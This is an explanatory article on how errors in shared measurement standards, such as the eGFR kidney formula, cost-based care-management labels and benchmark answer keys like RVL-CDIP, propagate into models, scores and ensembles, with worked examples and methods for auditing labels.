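# How a flawed shared measurement standard affects every model built on it

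## Shared measurement standards and the ways models depend on them

A shared measurement standard is a measure, formula, label set or grading rule that many separate models, datasets or evaluations use. For example, hospitals across a country estimate kidney function with one formula, and AI developers score their language models against the same published answer keys. Correcting or redefining such a standard affects everything built on it, though the kind and size of the effect vary.

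On 1 December 2021, Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, put a new kidney formula into its electronic records. The formula uses a blood test to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood, a value called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). The software did the calculation, so doctors had nothing to do differently. In *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*, Cusick, Chertow and colleagues (2024) found that the new values were on average 10% lower than the old formula's for patients recorded as Black and 5% higher for everyone else, although the patients' kidneys had not changed. A new formula does not by itself alter the prediction models that take eGFR as an input. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which doctors use to decide who should see a kidney specialist, kept the coefficients that its developers had fitted with the older formula. More than a year later, *The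 Kidney Failure Risk Equation* (2023), a study of 59 groups of patients, explained this by noting that nobody had yet fully tested the new formula in that model.

### Constructs, measures and error

A construct is the thing one wants to measure. In the Stanford case it is kidney function; elsewhere it might be the quality of an answer or a model's ability to reason. A measure is the procedure that produces a number or label for the construct, usually from something easier to observe. eGFR, for example, is calculated from creatinine, a waste product in the blood that any laboratory can test for. A reference measurement is a more trusted and usually more expensive measurement used to check the everyday one. For kidneys this is measured GFR, in which staff give the patient a tracer substance and track how quickly the body clears it. Many constructs, including reasoning ability, have no reference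 measurement.

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, distinguishes systematic error, which stays constant or varies predictably when a measurement is repeated, from random error, which varies unpredictably. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate the difference with a person's height. If someone is measured many times with an unbiased ruler, the average approaches their true height. Heights taken from dating profiles remain too high on average however many profiles are collected, because men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more. Subtracting the average overstatement from everybody would still leave the men's heights too high and the women's too low. One can correct a systematic error only after finding out that it exists and whom it affects.

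### Where a standard enters

A standard can be an input to a model. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation combines eGFR with age, sex and the amount of protein in the urine to estimate the risk of kidney failure over two and five years. A different eGFR formula gives the model a different number for the same patient on the same day. Sometimes this matters very little. In *Similar predictive performance and clinical utility of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation*, Créon, Magnani and colleagues (2026) switched to a European eGFR formula for 27,125 patients in Stockholm and found that the model separated high-risk from low-risk patients about as well as before.

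The same quantity can be a training label, the thing a model learns to predict. In *Examination of alternative eGFR definitions on the performance of deep learning models*, researchers trained networks to detect chronic kidney disease from photographs of the back of the eye. For two of their three definitions of the disease, they labelled people with an eGFR below 60 as diseased and people above 90 as healthy, and excluded everyone in between from training. eGFR is not an input to these networks, but the formula for it determined which group each photograph went into, and a new formula would move some of them.

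An answer key is used later, to score a finished model. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics word problems that developers use to test multi-step reasoning in language models. A response counts as correct if it exactly matches the answer in the key. If that answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem loses the point, and correcting the key changes the score without changing the model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the test.

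Finally, the cut-off in a decision rule can depend on a shared standard, though the rule may involve no model. Doctors commonly treat an eGFR below 60 as a sign of chronic kidney disease. A formula that shifts everyone's eGFR by two units can reverse the diagnosis of a patient at 59 but not that of a patient at 85.

These uses build on one another. Guidelines recommend the Kidney Failure Risk Equation for people whose eGFR lies between 10 and 60, so eGFR helps determine who gets a risk score as well as what the score is. The guidelines then recommend referral to a specialist once the five-year risk passes 3 to 5%. Datasets also reuse other datasets. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from existing ones, and 7.7% took their items only from another benchmark. Someone using one of these benchmarks may depend on an answer key they have never looked at.

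### Why people share standards

If every hospital and laboratory picked its own measure, they might be less exposed to a flaw in any one standard, but they would lose mainly comparability. Créon and colleagues note that the European and American formulas differ by a median of about 5 units, and by as much as 25 in some individuals. A patient who moved between clinics with different formulas could appear to lose a good part of their kidney function. In a letter to health professionals, the National Kidney Foundation, an American patient organisation, gives a similar reason for uniform reporting, which is that patients need to understand their results and clinicians need to act on them.

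Language-model test results can easily stop being comparable even when everyone uses the same questions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of its rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large evaluation that, unlike the new study, included worked examples in its prompts. The rank correlation with HELM averaged only 0.25 on four benchmarks where a free-form response had to match a label, and 0.74 on the other ten (1 would mean the same order). Only three models appeared in both studies, so these figures are rough, but the low one comes from a difference in prompting that someone reading the two leaderboards would probably not notice.

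The second reason to share a standard is to save work and money. Measured GFR is too laborious for routine use, and few teams have the resources to write and check thousands of test questions when a published set already exists. The third reason is regulation, broadly defined to include clinical guidelines. A rule such as "refer above 3%" only works if everyone calculates the percentage in the same way.

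Whenever the standard changes, laboratories also stop sharing a single standard for a while. At Stanford, the new kidney formula took about nine months to reach 90% of use. University of Rochester Medicine Labs' *Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (2022) gives the changeover date as 1 March 2022, while NorDx's notice to its users, *Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Changes*, gives 24 June 2025. For more than three years, then, "eGFR" on an American laboratory report could refer to different calculations.

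### Error, redefinition and misuse

People say that a standard "was wrong" about three quite different situations, and the right response depends on which one they are in.

Comparison with arterial blood samples shows that pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, read too high more often in patients with dark skin. The old readings were already wrong when nurses took them, so past decisions that relied on them may need review. A better device would give readings closer to the patient's actual oxygen level.

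Sometimes people change the definition by convention. The 2021 kidney formula dropped race as a variable because, according to a laboratory memo from University of Rochester Medicine Labs, race is a social construct and including it in medical equations can have unintended consequences. Cusick and colleagues note that in validation studies the new formula gave values below measured GFR for Black patients and above it for others. A person could accept those measurements and still disagree about whether race belongs in the formula. The old values follow a different rule, so they aren't errors like a bad oximeter reading, but anyone comparing old records with new ones has to convert between them. The change can have large effects. In the cohort of *When equations disagree*, up to 29% of patients no longer met the criteria for kidney disease under the 2021 formula.

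Sometimes the standard is sound, but people use it for something it doesn't measure. The best-documented case is an algorithm that American health systems bought to find patients who needed extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with the insurance claims used to calculate them and the patients' later health records. The algorithm used one year's claims, without race, to produce a risk score for the next. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The software prompted doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th.

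The score was supposed to reflect need for care. What the developers had trained it to predict was total medical spending. To see whether this mattered, the researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score. Write R for the score and Y for some later outcome. The score is equally well calibrated for both groups if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

that is, if patients with equal scores have the same outcome on average, whatever their race. With cost as Y, this roughly held: at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. With health as Y it failed badly. At the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. The explanation is that Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, largely because of unequal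 access to care and unequal treatment within it. An accurate forecast of spending therefore had to understate how ill they were.

The researchers then simulated a fairer cut-off by replacing healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups near the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained three new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% ranked by the model trained on total cost, 21.0% for avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% for the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a label combining health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic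 conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because diagnoses depend on seeing a doctor. But people with less access to care presumably have more undiagnosed illness, which would make the real gap wider than the measured one. Laboratory results also showed worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia among Black patients at equal scores. A stronger defence of the cost label is that the programme existed partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that the choice was reasonable on its face, but reply that such programmes work mainly by preventing crises and increase some other kinds of spending.

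The billing data were sound, and the use of cost as a standard extended far beyond one company. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms of this type, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The industry therefore trained and evaluated its models against the same standard, so a model could score very well while missing sick people.

### Construct validity

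The problem here is poor construct validity, social scientists' term for the degree to which a measure captures the construct that people use it for. Jacobs and Wallach brought the idea into the study of algorithmic fairness, along with reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements agree. Loosely, random error makes a measure unreliable, and systematic error makes it invalid. Medical spending is highly reliable, since two clerks adding up the same bills will get the same total.

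Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, and the care-management algorithm does well on some of them. It has face validity, meaning that its values look plausible, because sicker people tend to cost more. It does worse on content validity, which requires a measure to cover what belongs to the construct and leave out the rest, because spending reflects access to care as well as health. Discriminant validity concerns whether the measure accidentally tracks something else. Here it tracked race. Only 18% of the patients selected for the programme were Black, although Black Americans are in worse health on average. Predictive validity concerns relevant facts that did not go into the measure, and Black and White patients with equal predicted costs differed in health. Hypothesis validity requires results that fit well-founded beliefs about the construct, and consequential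 validity covers what happens to people when someone acts on the numbers.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. It needs particular care with a shared standard, because models whose labels have the same flaw can agree with one another, however many are compared. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It counts a new arrest as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also count arrests, but that agreement would not be evidence that any of them measures crime.

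This problem is awkward in AI evaluation because there is seldom a validated measure to compare with. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity. Lacking a trusted reference, Desai and colleagues compared groups of benchmarks with each other. They reasoned that if several benchmarks measure bias, models should rank similarly on all of them and less similarly on benchmarks for other things.

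BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, is often the only bias test in the documents accompanying new commercial models. Yet the model rankings from its accuracy score correlated more strongly with those from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks, by a margin of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). One possible reason is that the accuracy score does not distinguish prejudice from carelessness with evidence. For example, one question describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct response is that nobody can tell from the passage, but either a prejudiced model or a careless one may pick the man.

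This is weaker evidence than Obermeyer and colleagues had, since there is no equivalent of a blood test for bias. Capable models also tend to do well on most tests, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this general ability, so it could explain part of the BBQ result. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the same procedure gave the opposite result for OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests. OR-Bench's rankings were much closer to those of other tests of needless refusal than to those of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension benchmarks.

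## How an error in the standard changes a model and its score

Small made-up examples are enough to show most of what a flawed standard does as an input, a training label or an answer key.

### Errors in an input

Suppose a researcher fits a straight line that predicts an outcome y from some quantity x, such as kidney function. The researcher never sees x itself, only a reading w = x + u, where the error u is random, averages zero and has nothing to do with x or y. The slope of the fitted line is the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w. Random error leaves the covariance alone but spreads the readings out, so

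observed slope = true slope × var(x) / (var(x) + var(u)).

If the true values x have variance 100 and the measurement errors u have variance 25, the estimated slope is 100/125 = 0.8 of the true slope, so a true slope of 2 comes out as 1.6. Epidemiologists call this regression dilution. *Reflection on modern methods* gives the same formula for the fraction. Researchers can estimate the fraction by measuring some people more than once.

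For prediction, though, the smaller slope is correct. If x and the error are both normally distributed, a patient whose reading is 10 above average can be expected to have a true value only 8 above average, because part of a high reading is usually measurement error. Multiplying the 10 by 1.6 gives 16, the same as multiplying the 8 by 2.

Predictions go wrong when the amount of error changes but the model doesn't. Suppose the hospital buys a perfect instrument. A patient who reads 10 above average now really is 10 above average, and their outcome will be 20 above average. The unchanged model still predicts 16, which is too close to the average. A model fitted on perfect readings and then used with noisy ones makes the opposite error, predicting 20 where the outcome averages 16.

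Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated what happens when an input's readings become more or less precise after a model is fitted. They used logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, fitting each model on 2,000 simulated patients, testing it on another 2,000, and repeating this 10,000 times per scenario. They measured ranking with the c-statistic, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't (0.5 is guessing). When the readings became more precise, the c-statistic of a one-input model rose from 0.655 to 0.745. But the median calibration slope, which should be 1, was 3.1, meaning that real differences in risk (on the log-odds scale) were about three times as large as the predicted ones. When the readings became less precise, the c-statistic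 fell from 0.745 to 0.655 and the slope was 0.38. The simulated measurement errors were large, with a standard deviation up to twice that of the input, so most real revisions should have smaller effects. Including a second input whose measurement stayed the same also reduced the effect.

When a model has several inputs, error in one also changes the weights of the others. Suppose y depends only on x₁, with a slope of 1. Another input, x₂, has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.5 with x₁, and both have a variance of 100. If x₁ picks up random error with a variance of 25, a regression on both inputs gives x₁ a weight of 0.75 and x₂ a weight of 0.125. x₂ receives a weight because it contains information about x₁ that the noisy reading has lost. *Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables* makes a similar point about epidemiology, where researchers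 often allow for error in the exposure they are studying but ignore it in the variables they adjust for. When a standard is revised, then, adjusting only the revised input's coefficient isn't enough. If the new standard removes the error from x₁, the weight on x₂ should drop to zero.

A uniform rescaling is easier to deal with because refitting the model corrects for it. Suppose a model predicts 10 + 2x, and a revision lowers every x by 10%. Refitting raises the coefficient from 2 to about 2.22 and leaves the predictions unchanged. Without refitting, the prediction for a patient whose reading drops from 50 to 45 falls from 110 to 100. Everyone's prediction changes, but the patients stay in the same order, so a test of ranking doesn't detect the change.

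*Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) reports simulations with a million patients. Adding a constant to every reading, or multiplying every reading by a constant, barely changed how well the survival models ranked patients, but it did change the average predicted risk. Across all scenarios, some of which also included random error, the ratio of observed to expected outcomes ranged from 0.89 to 1.19 instead of staying at 1. A hospital that monitors only ranking would miss the change in predicted risk, even though its referral threshold would now select different people.

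An error that affects only one group may be impossible to undo. A device might read 3 points too high for one patient in five and correctly for the rest. If the record shows who the affected patients are, an analyst can subtract 3 from their readings or refit the model with a separate term for them. Otherwise, the true value behind a reading of 91 could be 91 or 88. The analyst can subtract the average error of 0.6 from every reading, but that leaves the affected patients 2.4 points too high and everyone else 0.6 too low. Other inputs may help identify who is affected, but rarely well enough to correct individual readings. Pulse oximeters have roughly this kind of error.

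### Errors in training labels

Models tolerate random mistakes in their training labels well. Suppose an annotator flips 20% of the labels in a yes-or-no dataset at random. In a group of similar patients of whom 90% have the disease, 74% of the labels will be positive (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). In a group of whom 30% have it, 38% will be. The first figure is still above 50% and the second still below, so a classifier with enough data makes the same yes-or-no decisions as it would with correct labels. However, its probabilities are too close to 50%, and the gap between the groups has shrunk from 60 points to 36. Detecting a gap 0.6 times as large takes roughly 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many examples.

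In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their network still reached more than 90% accuracy on the test. With ten possible digits, the correct label appears about 11 times for every 10 appearances of each wrong one, and with enough data a network can learn from that small difference. Their results also held when the wrong labels favoured easily confused classes. The important condition seems to be that the correct label stays the most common one for each recognisable kind of example.

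A systematic flaw can break that condition. If annotators file every memo on headed paper under "letter", that becomes the most common label for such pages, and a model will learn it. Collecting more data from the same annotators only makes the model more confident. A test set labeled by the same annotators won't reveal the problem either. If 100 of 1,000 test pages are memos on headed paper, a model that copies the mistake and gets everything else right scores 100%, while a model that classifies every page correctly scores 90%. The same can happen with preference data, where a wrong label marks the worse of two answers as better.

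This is a serious problem for COMPAS and other tools that count a new arrest as reoffending. Suppose that 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group and 70% in the other. A model trained on arrests will learn risks of 20% and 28%. Those figures will look perfectly calibrated when tested on arrests, although the groups reoffend equally often. In real data, nobody knows what share of reoffenders is arrested in each group. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova therefore asked in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) how large the difference would have to be to change the conclusion of a fairness test. In two criminal justice datasets, even small biases in the labels were enough to put the conclusion in doubt.

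### Errors in an answer key

Let e be the share of test items whose key is wrong. A model earns points in two ways, by answering correctly keyed items correctly and by matching the wrong answer on the others:

observed score = (1 − e) × accuracy on correctly keyed items + e × agreement with the wrong key.

In this example, the key is wrong on 10% of items (e = 10%). Model A is right on 95% of both the correctly keyed and the wrongly keyed items and never matches a wrong key, so it scores 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%. Model B is right on 92% of the correctly keyed items and matches 60% of the wrong keys, so it scores 82.8% + 6% = 88.8%. Model B scores 3.3 points higher, but its true accuracy is at most 86.8%, because it is wrong wherever it matches a wrong key.

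If the two models matched the wrong keys equally often, the errors would only narrow the gap between their scores, and a 3-point lead for A on the correctly keyed items would show up as 2.7 points. B overtakes A once it matches wrong keys at a rate more than 27 percentage points above A's. This could easily happen if B has trained on labels with the same flaw as the key and A hasn't.

Under the formula, a model that is always right scores 1 − e, provided every key counted as wrong is in fact wrong. Any higher score comes partly from reproducing errors in the keys.

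Sometimes developers use a language model as the judge and treat its answers as correct. A perfect model then scores only as high as the judge's accuracy, and an exact copy of the judge scores 100%. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice answers from 71 models on HELM. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often most for models from the judge's company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

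### The RVL-CDIP audit

RVL-CDIP is the main benchmark for software that sorts documents by type. It contains 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice, all from documents that American tobacco companies released because of lawsuits. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) surveyed 34 papers with results on the benchmark and found that 23 had tested document classification on no other dataset. The highest reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%.

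Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page for the audit, and the project lead reviewed each label that they rejected or doubted. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong: 5.2% of all pages fit none of the categories, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fit a second category as well as the one given. The error rate was 31% among pages labelled "letter" and 1.5% among those labelled "resume". The mistakes also followed a pattern, since 84% of the pages that the reviewers moved from "letter" to another category were memos.

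The dataset's creators never published definitions of the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. They accept that another team would draw some boundaries differently, especially between letters and memos. On a sample of 1,500 pages, agreement between reviewers was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 10.5% error rate is therefore less certain than one for, say, arithmetic problems would be.

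Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a score of 98.8%. If the test set has the same error rate as the whole dataset, the formula above implies that the model reproduced at least 89% of the wrong labels. A direct count gives the same figure. Reviewers found errors on 4,317 of the test set's 40,000 pages. A score of 98.8% allows 480 misses, so even if every miss fell on one of those pages, the model matched 3,837 of the faulty labels. Some of those matches are defensible, because 640 of the 4,317 pages fit two categories, including the one given. Excluding these pages lowers the minimum to 87%. Outsiders can't easily improve on this bound because the model's developers haven't released the trained classifier.

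There is direct evidence that other models reproduce the wrong labels. Reviewers could assign a single correct category to 1,166 of the faulty test pages. LayoutLMv3, a widely used model that reads a page's text, layout and image, gave the old wrong label on 75.8% of these pages and the correct one on 15.7%. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies gave the old label on 56.8% and the correct one on 34.6%.

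The table shows the results after Larson and Leach corrected the key and then retrained the models on corrected labels. The corrected key omits pages without a single clear label. The outside documents are 1,002 mostly recent pages from other sources.

| Model | Original key (%) | Corrected key (%) | Corrected key, retrained (%) | Outside documents (%) | Outside documents, retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
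| Donut | 95.2 | 94.9 | not retrained | 78.9 | not retrained |
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8 | 94.6 | 97.5 | 83.7 | 97.2 |
| Linear model, text and image features | 93.1 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 89.8 | 97.3 |
| DiT (image only) | 92.8 | 93.1 | 95.9 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
| Linear model, word frequencies | 88.9 | 91.2 | 93.4 | 84.6 | 85.7 |

Donut and LayoutLMv3 scored highest of the models in the audit under the old key, and they were the only ones to lose accuracy under the new one. The linear model with text and image features moved from fifth to second among the 15 models trained on the dataset.

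Retraining raised LayoutLMv3's score by 2.7 points on the benchmark but by more than 13 on outside documents, which shows how much damage the old test did not detect. Nearly all of the outside gain came from handwritten pages. The model recognised between 16 and 31% of these before retraining and 93% afterwards. The word-frequency classifier gained only about one point on outside documents.

Software that searches for label errors had the same problem. One common method, confident learning, trains a model on the labels and flags those that conflict with the model's confident predictions. It estimated an error rate of 2 to 6% on the test pages, but the reviewers had found errors or unresolved doubts on 11.8%. It caught at most 23% of the wrong labels, because the model had learned the annotators' habits.

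A model can reliably match a wrong label only if something on the page predicts that label. Here, one clue was the identification codes that lawyers had stamped on about 92% of the pages for the lawsuits, since pages with neighbouring numbers tend to share a category. A classifier that was given only features of the codes was right 69% of the time, against about 6% by chance. Erasing the codes from the test pages cut Donut's accuracy from 95.2% to 84.2%.

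The models seem to have used the codes mainly where the page didn't support its label. Without the codes, image models lost 12 to 18 points on pages that fit no category, fit several or left the reviewers unsure, and 2 to 4 points on the rest. After retraining on corrected labels, no model lost more than 1.5 points over the whole test when the codes were removed.

At least 35.2% of the test pages also had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, often the same form filled in with different details. Models trained on RVL-CDIP were 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate on the pages without one. Most models that had never trained on it did about equally well on both sets, so the pages without duplicates were probably no harder. However, duplicates don't seem to be the main reason models reproduce wrong labels, because pages with faulty or doubtful labels had duplicates less often than correctly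 labelled pages (28% compared with 36%).

The effects of the defects overlap, so a published score can't be corrected by adding or subtracting a separate amount for each one. For LayoutLMv3, the separate effects of correcting the labels, removing the codes and removing the duplicates add up to a gain of about half a point. When Larson and Leach made all three changes together, the gain was 1.7 points. One reason is that the pages without duplicates contain more wrong labels, so part of the apparent benefit of duplicates was due to label errors.

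RVL-CDIP also comes without machine-readable text, so each team runs its own text-recognition software, and switching programs changed accuracy by 4 to 8 points. Successive versions of LayoutLM differ by less than one point. The published scores therefore can't show which of the leading models is best.

### Averaging and voting across models

Combining several models is a common way to reduce error, but it does little about an error they share. Write each model's error as c + d, where c is the same for every model and d is independent from one model to the next. If c has variance s and d has variance v, then averaging k models leaves c untouched and divides the variance of the rest by k:

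variance of the average's error = s + v/k.

With s = 4 and v = 10, a single model has an error variance of 14. Averaging ten models reduces it to 5 and averaging a hundred reduces it to 4.1, but no number of models can bring it below 4. The second model removes 5 units of variance, while the eleventh removes only about 0.09. If the standard is off by a constant amount, the average is off by that amount too.

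In an extreme example, some pages in RVL-CDIP are placeholders that contain only a notice that the image is not available online, and most of these are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 placeholders in the test set, so a vote among the classifiers would also have given the wrong label.

The formula is a slightly different form of an old one. *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026) writes it in terms of ρ, the correlation between two models' errors, and notes that it matches the formula for the risk of a portfolio of equally weighted shares. In the example above, ρ is 4/14, or about 0.29. *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* had earlier shown that combining N classifiers reduces the error that averaging can remove to 1/N of its size if their mistakes are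 independent, and doesn't reduce it at all if their mistakes are perfectly correlated.

Language models don't make errors independently. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, because when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake.

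Majority voting works less well when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

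Developers also use panels of language models to judge other models' answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine was equivalent to about two independent judges and that adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges amounted to only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes when it measured whether each judge matched the reference label.

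Shared errors matter even when nobody combines the models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, around 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so shared error doesn't explain the whole difference. But if one firm's model misjudges an applicant, the next firm's model is likely to misjudge them in the same way.

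Choosing less similar models helps somewhat. In the 32-judge study, replacing one or two of the strongest judges with weaker but less redundant ones improved the panel's accuracy and its number of effective votes. This works only for mistakes that some of the available judges don't make. If all the judges have learned the same faulty labels, reducing s requires a standard with different errors.

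## How to establish that a standard is wrong, and by how much

Agreement among models that share a flawed standard can't expose the flaw, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Sometimes there is a reference measurement to compare the standard against. If not, people have to check labels or answers by hand, either in a random sample or among items that some method has flagged as suspicious.

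### Comparing with a reference measurement

The most direct test is to measure the same cases with both the standard and a reference method, then subtract the reference value from the standard's value in each case. The average difference estimates the systematic error. The spread of the differences reflects random error, including any in the reference.

An overall average can hide an error that affects one group. Suppose a study of 200 patients tests the earlier device, which reads 3 points too high for one patient in five, and the differences within each group have a standard deviation of 4. The average difference across all patients is 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 1.2, which a manufacturer could fairly call negligible. Among the 40 affected patients, the average is 3, with an interval from 1.8 to 4.2. With only 10 affected patients, the interval would be 0.5 to 5.5, so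 researchers need to decide in advance how many people to recruit from each group. They should also compare the differences at low, middle and high values, because a formula can overestimate in sick patients and underestimate in healthy ones and still be right on average.

The reason each patient had the reference test can also bias the comparison. Doctors often order one because the everyday reading looked alarmingly low. Some of those readings are low by chance, so the standard will appear to read too low in these patients even if it has no systematic error.

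### Relabelling a random sample

For labels and answer keys, the equivalent is to draw a random sample of items and have trained people label them from scratch. If 30 of 500 items turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 6%. Its standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 500), or about 1.06 percentage points, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is about 4% to 8%. The size of the full dataset barely affects this interval if the dataset is much larger than the sample. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many items.

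That interval accounts only for sampling error and is valid only if the checkers are right. *HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models make decisions that fit a given character, describes a fairly careful check. Four experts who had not helped to build the benchmark reviewed 176 of its questions. Three of them chose the best of four answers without seeing the key, so they couldn't accept a keyed answer just because it looked reasonable. All three picked the keyed answer on 157 questions, and two of the three did on the other 19. The fourth expert then approved the key on all 19, but knew which answer was keyed when comparing it with the alternatives. Even if we accept these judgments, finding no errors in 176 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.7%, since at that rate one in twenty samples of this size would contain none.

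When errors are rare, two checkers can agree on nearly every item and still disagree about which ones are wrong. In *BenchBench* (2026), which tests how well language models write benchmark questions, two people looked for fatal flaws in 146 questions and gave the same verdict on 97.3% of them, mostly because neither found a flaw. Between them they flagged five questions, but they agreed on only one of those. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was just 0.32. The rate of fatal flaws was 0.7% counting only the question both flagged, and 3.4% counting all five.

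A sample can also miss errors that people notice only after seeing many examples. Before the full review of RVL-CDIP, Larson and Leach had checked 1,000 training pages from each of the 16 categories and estimated an error rate of 8.1%. The comparable figure from the full review was 9.0%, a difference of about twice the sampling error. They suggest that people who go through an entire category see more borderline pages, and that some patterns show up only across many pages, such as press releases appearing under both "news article" and "presentation".

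### Confident learning

Random checking is slow when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer reads a hundred items, on average, to find one mistake. Many audits therefore use a program to choose which items people check. The best-known method is confident learning. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described it in *Confident Learning* (2019) and released it as a free software package called cleanlab.

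The method starts by training a model on the existing labels and recording the probability it gives to every class for every item. These probabilities must be out-of-sample, meaning that the model didn't train on that item, because a model can memorise a wrong label. The usual solution is cross-validation, which involves splitting the data into, say, five parts, training on four, predicting the fifth, and repeating until every part has been predicted.

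Next, each class gets its own threshold. For class j it is the average probability of j among the items that carry the label j:

t(j) = average of p(j | item) over all items labelled j.

If the model tends to assign high probabilities to memos, the threshold for "memo" is high. This keeps overconfidence about one class from filling the list of suspected errors.

The program then counts items in a matrix of given labels against likely labels. An item labelled i goes into the cell for (i, j) if its probability for j reaches t(j). If it reaches several thresholds, the most probable of those classes wins, and if it reaches none, the item isn't counted. Suppose the thresholds are 0.7 for "letter" and 0.8 for "memo". A page labelled "letter" with a memo probability of 0.85 counts as a likely memo, while one with a memo probability of 0.75 reaches neither threshold and drops out. For 1,000 pages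 with each label, the matrix might look like this:

| Given label | Likely letter | Likely memo | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Memo | 40 | 760 | 200 |

Scaling each row up to 1,000 pages gives an estimated 250 memos labelled "letter" and 50 letters labelled "memo". That is 300 errors in 2,000 pages, or 15%. The program ranks the pages by how far the probability of the given label falls below that of the most probable other label, and passes the 300 most doubtful to reviewers. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes another version, which sets a separate quota for each class.

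The estimate assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class. A leopard may be more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but those chances must be the same for every leopard. Labelling memos as letters when they are on headed paper violates this assumption, and a more accurate model may then find fewer of the wrong labels. Of the eleven models that Larson and Leach tried with confident learning, LayoutLMv3 was the most accurate on the benchmark and found the smallest share of the wrong labels, 10.5%.

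### Errors in ten well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller drew wide attention to the problem with *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). They used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten popular datasets of images, text and audio, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check the flagged items. For each item, five workers chose the given label, the model's alternative, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three chose the given label.

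On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the suspected errors they checked. The confirmed errors implied an average error rate of at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST to 10.12% in QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. Researchers commonly use ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs as a test set. The program flagged 5,440 of these images, and workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the set.

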